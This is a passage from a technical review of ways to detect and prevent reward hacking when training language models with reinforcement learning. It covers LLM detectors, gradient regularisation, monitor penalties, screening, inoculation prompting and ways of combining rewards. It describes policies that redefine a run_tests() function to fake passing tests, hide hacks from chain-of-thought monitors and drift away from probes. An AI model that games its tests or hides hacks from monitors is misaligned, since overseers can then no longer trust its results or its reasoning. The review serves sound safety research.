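### Language models as detectors

The simplest detector is a language model that reads the transcript. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) combined eleven public datasets of hacked and honest outputs into a benchmark of 92,761 entries. They gave six inexpensive models 5,021 outputs from six of the datasets and asked for the probability that each was a hack. AUROC in the table is the probability that a detector ranks a random hack above a random honest output, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last two columns show accuracy separately for two datasets of agents using tools over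 many turns and for everything else.

| Detector | AUROC | FPR | Accuracy, tool use | Accuracy, other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 3.5% | 80.2% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 2.2% | 82.5% | 95.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.960 | 9.4% | Incomplete | Incomplete |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 6.4% | 81.2% | 91.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 6.2% | 76.2% | 88.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 35.3% | 83.0% | 73.6% |

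The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of honest outputs that a detector wrongly flags. Even a low FPR leaves reviewers with many false alarms to read when hacks are rare, which is also when a warning would be most useful. If 1% of 10,000 outputs are hacks and a detector catches 90% of them with an FPR of 2.2%, it flags 90 hacks and about 218 honest outputs, so fewer than a third of its alarms are real.

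Four of the detectors were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on tool use. The tool-use transcripts are longer, but they also differ in the kinds of hack and in how people collected and labelled them, so length may not be the cause. The same four detectors were 91% to 95% accurate on outputs that pad their length or otherwise game a style-based score.

Changes to the detectors helped in some cases and hurt in others. Removing the written reasoning from the transcripts raised a small Qwen model's AUROC from 0.779 to 0.849 but lowered Qwen 3.5 Flash's from 0.977 to 0.950 on a smaller sample. Quan and colleagues also fine-tuned the small model six times, each time leaving out a different dataset and testing on it. Fine-tuning raised average AUROC from 0.859 to 0.895, but on one dataset AUROC fell from 0.869 to 0.729. When the test outputs came from the same datasets as the training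 outputs, AUROC was 0.997. A team that tests its detector on data like its training data could therefore greatly overestimate how well the detector handles a new exploit.

No policy had trained against any of these detectors. The benchmark measures how well they recognise existing hacks, just as the offline tests of Master-RM measured its response to known junk answers.

### Avoiding sharp peaks in the reward

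Another approach is to change the training so that it's less likely to find exploits. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) starts from the idea that many exploits are sharp peaks in the judge's score. A judge may give a wrong answer full marks in one format and none when the format changes slightly. If true quality changes gradually between similar outputs, a sudden jump in the score is probably a mistake by the judge.

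Near a sharp peak, small changes to the weights change the reward a lot, so the gradient is large. The method subtracts a penalty for this from the objective:

average proxy reward − γ × (length of the reward's gradient)²

A larger γ pushes training more strongly towards flat regions. Calculating the penalty's effect exactly would be slow, so the training program estimates it by shifting the weights slightly along the gradient, calculating the gradient again and taking the difference. Each update needs a second gradient calculation but no extra model outputs.

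In the test with a weak judge, the policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B, was trained on grade-school math problems from GSM8K. The judge, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, could see the correct answers. In the ordinary run, the gradient grew just as the policy began to exploit the judge, and the true reward collapsed. The gradient penalty prevented the collapse and produced a better final model. The paper also reports that the gradient penalty gave better results than a KL penalty with learned reward models, and reduced fixation on format when the reward combined points for format and correctness.

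The proof supporting gradient regularisation assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, which isn't how language models choose words. It also covers only sharp peaks, and the researchers note that it doesn't rule out convergence to a region that is flat but wrong. A label check creates such a region because it gives every output with the right label the same reward, whatever the explanation. Gradient regularisation is therefore better suited to a judge that makes odd, narrow mistakes than to a reward that ignores the content.

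*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* (2026) uses a KL penalty to keep the model's processing of the prompt close to the starting model's. A language model assigns probabilities to the prompt's tokens as well as to its own output. The method applies the penalty only to the prompt's tokens, so it doesn't directly restrict what the policy writes. On three tasks, it kept hacking below 3%, compared with up to 100% under ordinary training, with equal or better accuracy. The method may help less if the starting model already writes the exploit, since training could make the exploit more common without changing how the model processes the prompt.

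### Penalties, screening and inoculation

A monitor that flags hacks can also be used in training. *Steering RL Training* (2025) compares ways of doing this on LeetCode programming problems. The environment checks each program by calling a function named run_tests(), but a program can define its own function with that name and replace the real tests. Before training, the policy, Qwen3-4B, used or attempted this trick in 0.09% of outputs. In every run without a defence, the trick became the dominant strategy within about 80 to 100 steps. The trained models hacked 79% of the test problems, while models trained without the loophole hacked almost none.

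The researchers tried three defences, with three runs of 200 steps for each version:

- **Penalty.** The training program subtracts the value of a correct solution from the reward of any output that the monitor flags.
- **Screening.** It leaves flagged outputs out of the update.
- **Inoculation prompting.** An extra instruction during training asks the model to exploit loopholes or simply to pass the tests. The developers remove it afterwards, in the hope that the model has learned to hack only on request.

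The monitors included a perfect one with access to the real test results, versions of it with some verdicts flipped at random, a judge (Claude Haiku 4.5), and a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations instead of its text.

| Monitor | Penalty | Screening |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | About 0% hacking | 0.9% hacking |
| Probe | 0% hacking | One of three runs hacked |
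| LLM judge | No run above 20% hacking | Two of three runs hacked |

With a perfect monitor, both defences led to better programming than training without the loophole, a result the researchers couldn't fully explain. Screening let some hacking through because it removes the hacks without discouraging related behaviour, such as redefining the test function in a program that is correct anyway. It can also fail suddenly, because when the monitor flags most of a batch, the few hacks it misses make up a large part of the update.

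The judge was right only about half the time during training, but it caught 85% to 95% of hacks, which was enough for the penalty to work. However, it also penalised many honest solutions, and programming performance suffered. At equal accuracy, models trained with screening scored 2.3 percentage points higher on programming than those trained with penalties.

Inoculation prompting did not reliably prevent hacking. After the instruction was removed, some models rarely hacked, while others hacked almost all the time. The instruction that prevented the most hacking also reduced programming performance the most.

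### How accurate a monitor has to be

Whether a penalty works depends on what hacking and honest work earn on average. In this environment, a correct solution is worth 3 points, valid code is worth 0.5, and the penalty is 3. Wong and colleagues, who extended the benchmark, considered a monitor that is right 90% of the time and a policy that solves 35% of its problems:

hacking: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

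honest attempt: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

Honest work earns a higher reward here. But GRPO compares outputs for the same problem, so the incentive to hack depends on the solve rate for that problem. On a problem that the policy never solves, an honest attempt earns 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, while hacking earns 0.8. With these rewards, honest work and hacking earn the same average reward at a solve rate of 20%.

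The break-even solve rate is 1 − J, where J is the monitor's recall minus its false positive rate, a measure Gupta and Joshi also use for verifiers. A monitor that is right 70% of the time on both hacks and honest solutions has a J of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so honest work earns more reward than hacking only on problems the policy solves more than 60% of the time. This may partly explain why adding easier problems reduces hacking.

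Raising the penalty to 4 would lower the average reward for hacking to −0.1 with the 90% monitor, but it would also punish wrongly flagged solutions more. The calculation doesn't predict every run, though. One of the three penalty runs with the 90% monitor ended in heavy hacking, while none with the 70% monitor went above 20%. Chance has a large effect on three short runs, particularly when the policy hardly ever tries the trick at first.

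In the extended benchmark, which used ten runs per setting and up to 400 steps, penalties from realistic monitors did much worse, and most runs ended in hacking. Policies trained against a judge wrote more explanatory text around their hacks. 29% of their hacks had an explanation after the code, compared with 5% in runs without a monitor, and the judge missed hacks with these explanations slightly more often.

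Policies trained against a probe first learned hacks that the probe had missed from the start. Later, their internal representations also shifted so that the probe scored the same text lower, even though the policies received only an ordinary penalty and no direct information about the probe.

The probe in *Steering RL Training* was trained on hacks from the same environment and this one on other data, which probably explains why the earlier results were so much better. Wong and colleagues also trained a probe on hacks from three runs in the same environment, and it suppressed hacking in repeats of those runs and in seven new ones. But in the new runs, the representations again shifted away from the probe, so it was becoming less reliable even though the hacking rate was low.

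### When a penalty creates another surface check

A monitor responds to signs of hacking, such as a suspicious line of code or a sentence in the reasoning about fooling the tests. Penalising these surface markers rewards their absence, so a policy can avoid the penalty by hacking without them.

The formula for the optimal policy shows how this can happen. Suppose a policy solves a hard problem honestly in 1% of its outputs, hacks it and mentions the hack in its reasoning in 8%, hacks it silently in 1%, and fails in 90%. Honest solutions and hacks receive a reward of 1, with a penalty of 1 for any hack mentioned in the reasoning. The table gives the share of each type of output as the KL penalty approaches zero.

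| Output | Start | No penalty on hacks | Penalty on mentioned hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| Hack, mentioned | 8% | 80% | 0% |
| Hack, silent | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| Failure | 90% | 0% | 0% |

The penalty raises the share of honest solutions from 10% to 50%. But half of the outputs are still hacks, and a monitor that reads the reasoning no longer detects any of them.

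Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and wasn't part of any production model, according to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

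If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while hacks the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Most of the 61% drop would then have come from a change in wording, and a team that counted suspicious words would have thought hacking had fallen by more than half.

In a comparable run where the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks at about the same rate throughout. This makes the penalty the likely cause, although only two runs were compared. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

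A model's reasoning may not stay informative, even if training doesn't target it directly. Pachocki (2026) reports in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what it writes in its reasoning, and expects more capable models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. The evidence comes from indirect measures, which the OpenAI team describes as imperfect.

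Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose rewarding reasoning that has high mutual information with the output, meaning that reading it makes the output easier to predict. The reward doesn't use a monitor, so there is none for the model to evade. They tested it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, one of them because it had been trained against a monitor. Monitoring improved in all three, and the reasoning became more consistent with the output. But a model may also earn this reward by simply stating the answer at the end of its reasoning, as it could with GRPO-CARE.

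It is safer to keep a monitor out of the reward, as with the trip wires for instruction following. When the monitor finds an exploit, the developers can close the loophole so that the exploit no longer earns a reward and the policy gains nothing by hiding it. For instance, they can run the real tests where the model's code can't replace them, or rename the trains as Helff and colleagues did.

### Adding rewards or requiring all of them

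Most recipes combine several checks, and how they combine them affects which exploits earn reward. For example, a recipe might use a label check that gives 0 or 1 and a judge that scores the explanation from 0 to 1. A sum gives each score half the weight, and a product multiplies them. A gate gives 1 if the label is right and the judge's score is at least 0.7, and 0 otherwise. The numbers in brackets are the GRPO advantages if the four outputs form a group.

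| Output | Label | Judge | Sum | Product | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right label, sound explanation | 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 (+1.41) | 0.9 (+1.72) | 1 (+1.73) |
| Right label, contradictory explanation | 1 | 0.1 | 0.55 (+0.16) | 0.1 (−0.40) | 0 (−0.58) |
| Wrong label, sound explanation | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 (−0.16) | 0 (−0.66) | 0 (−0.58) |
| Wrong label, poor explanation | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 (−1.41) | 0 (−0.66) | 0 (−0.58) |

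With the sum, the reward for the label makes up for the missing substance, so training reinforces the contradictory output. Giving the judge more weight would put that output below the group's average here, but it would still receive some reward for its label. The product and the gate both make the contradictory output less likely.

The product has a weakness when no output in the group is good. If a copy of the last output replaces the first, the product rewards become 0.1, 0, 0 and 0. The contradictory output then gets an advantage of +1.73, as much as a perfect answer would get under the gate. A slightly generous judge can cause this by leaving a score of 0.1. The gate gives all four outputs 0, so the model learns nothing from the group.

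This drawback of gates is why Guo and colleagues filtered their prompts by difficulty. Gates also reject more good work as checks are added. If three checks each accept 90% of good outputs and their errors are independent, only 73% of good outputs pass all three. But an exploit also has to get past every check. If two checks independently accept a particular bad output 20% and 10% of the time, both accept it only 2% of the time. Two judges from the same family may well make the same mistakes, so pairing a judge with a rule usually works better.

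A gate stops a label from earning reward when the judge rejects the explanation, but a bad explanation that the judge wrongly accepts still earns full reward. The hybrid verifiers in mathematics instead accept an answer that passes either the rules or the judge, so an exploit has to get past only one of them.

### What the defences cost and how long the tests ran

| Defence | Main extra cost | Tests so far |
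|---|---|---|
| TRACE | Several forced answers at each cutoff, for every output checked | Applied to checkpoints, not used as a reward |
| Gradient fingerprints | A gradient for every output, and 32 outputs to read | Applied to checkpoints, and used to select fine-tuning data |
| Gradient regularisation | A second gradient calculation per update | Training with reward models, rules and a weak judge |
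| Penalty | A monitor's verdict on every output, and some lost performance | Up to 400 steps, ten runs per setting |
| Screening | A monitor's verdict on every output, and smaller batches | 200 steps, three runs per setting |
| Inoculation prompting | Almost no computation, but some lost performance | 200 steps, three runs per setting |
| Gate | More groups without a learning signal | Training on instructions with IntentCheck |

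Monitoring was affordable in the LeetCode experiments. A plain run took about three hours on four H200 GPUs, while a run that also recorded activations for a probe took about three and a half hours on five and cost around $60. Recording activations therefore added roughly 46% to GPU time, an overhead the researchers think they could reduce considerably. Some other precautions, such as exposure audits and CALIF, cost less.

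The short length of these tests is a bigger concern than their price. Hacking in the LeetCode environment appeared within 100 steps, so 200 steps were enough to see whether a defence delayed it, but many exploits take longer to develop. Policies took more than 400 steps to exploit the fine-tuned mathematics judge on one dataset and to learn self-praise in the experiments with planted biases. Gold scores under reasoning judges rose sharply even later.
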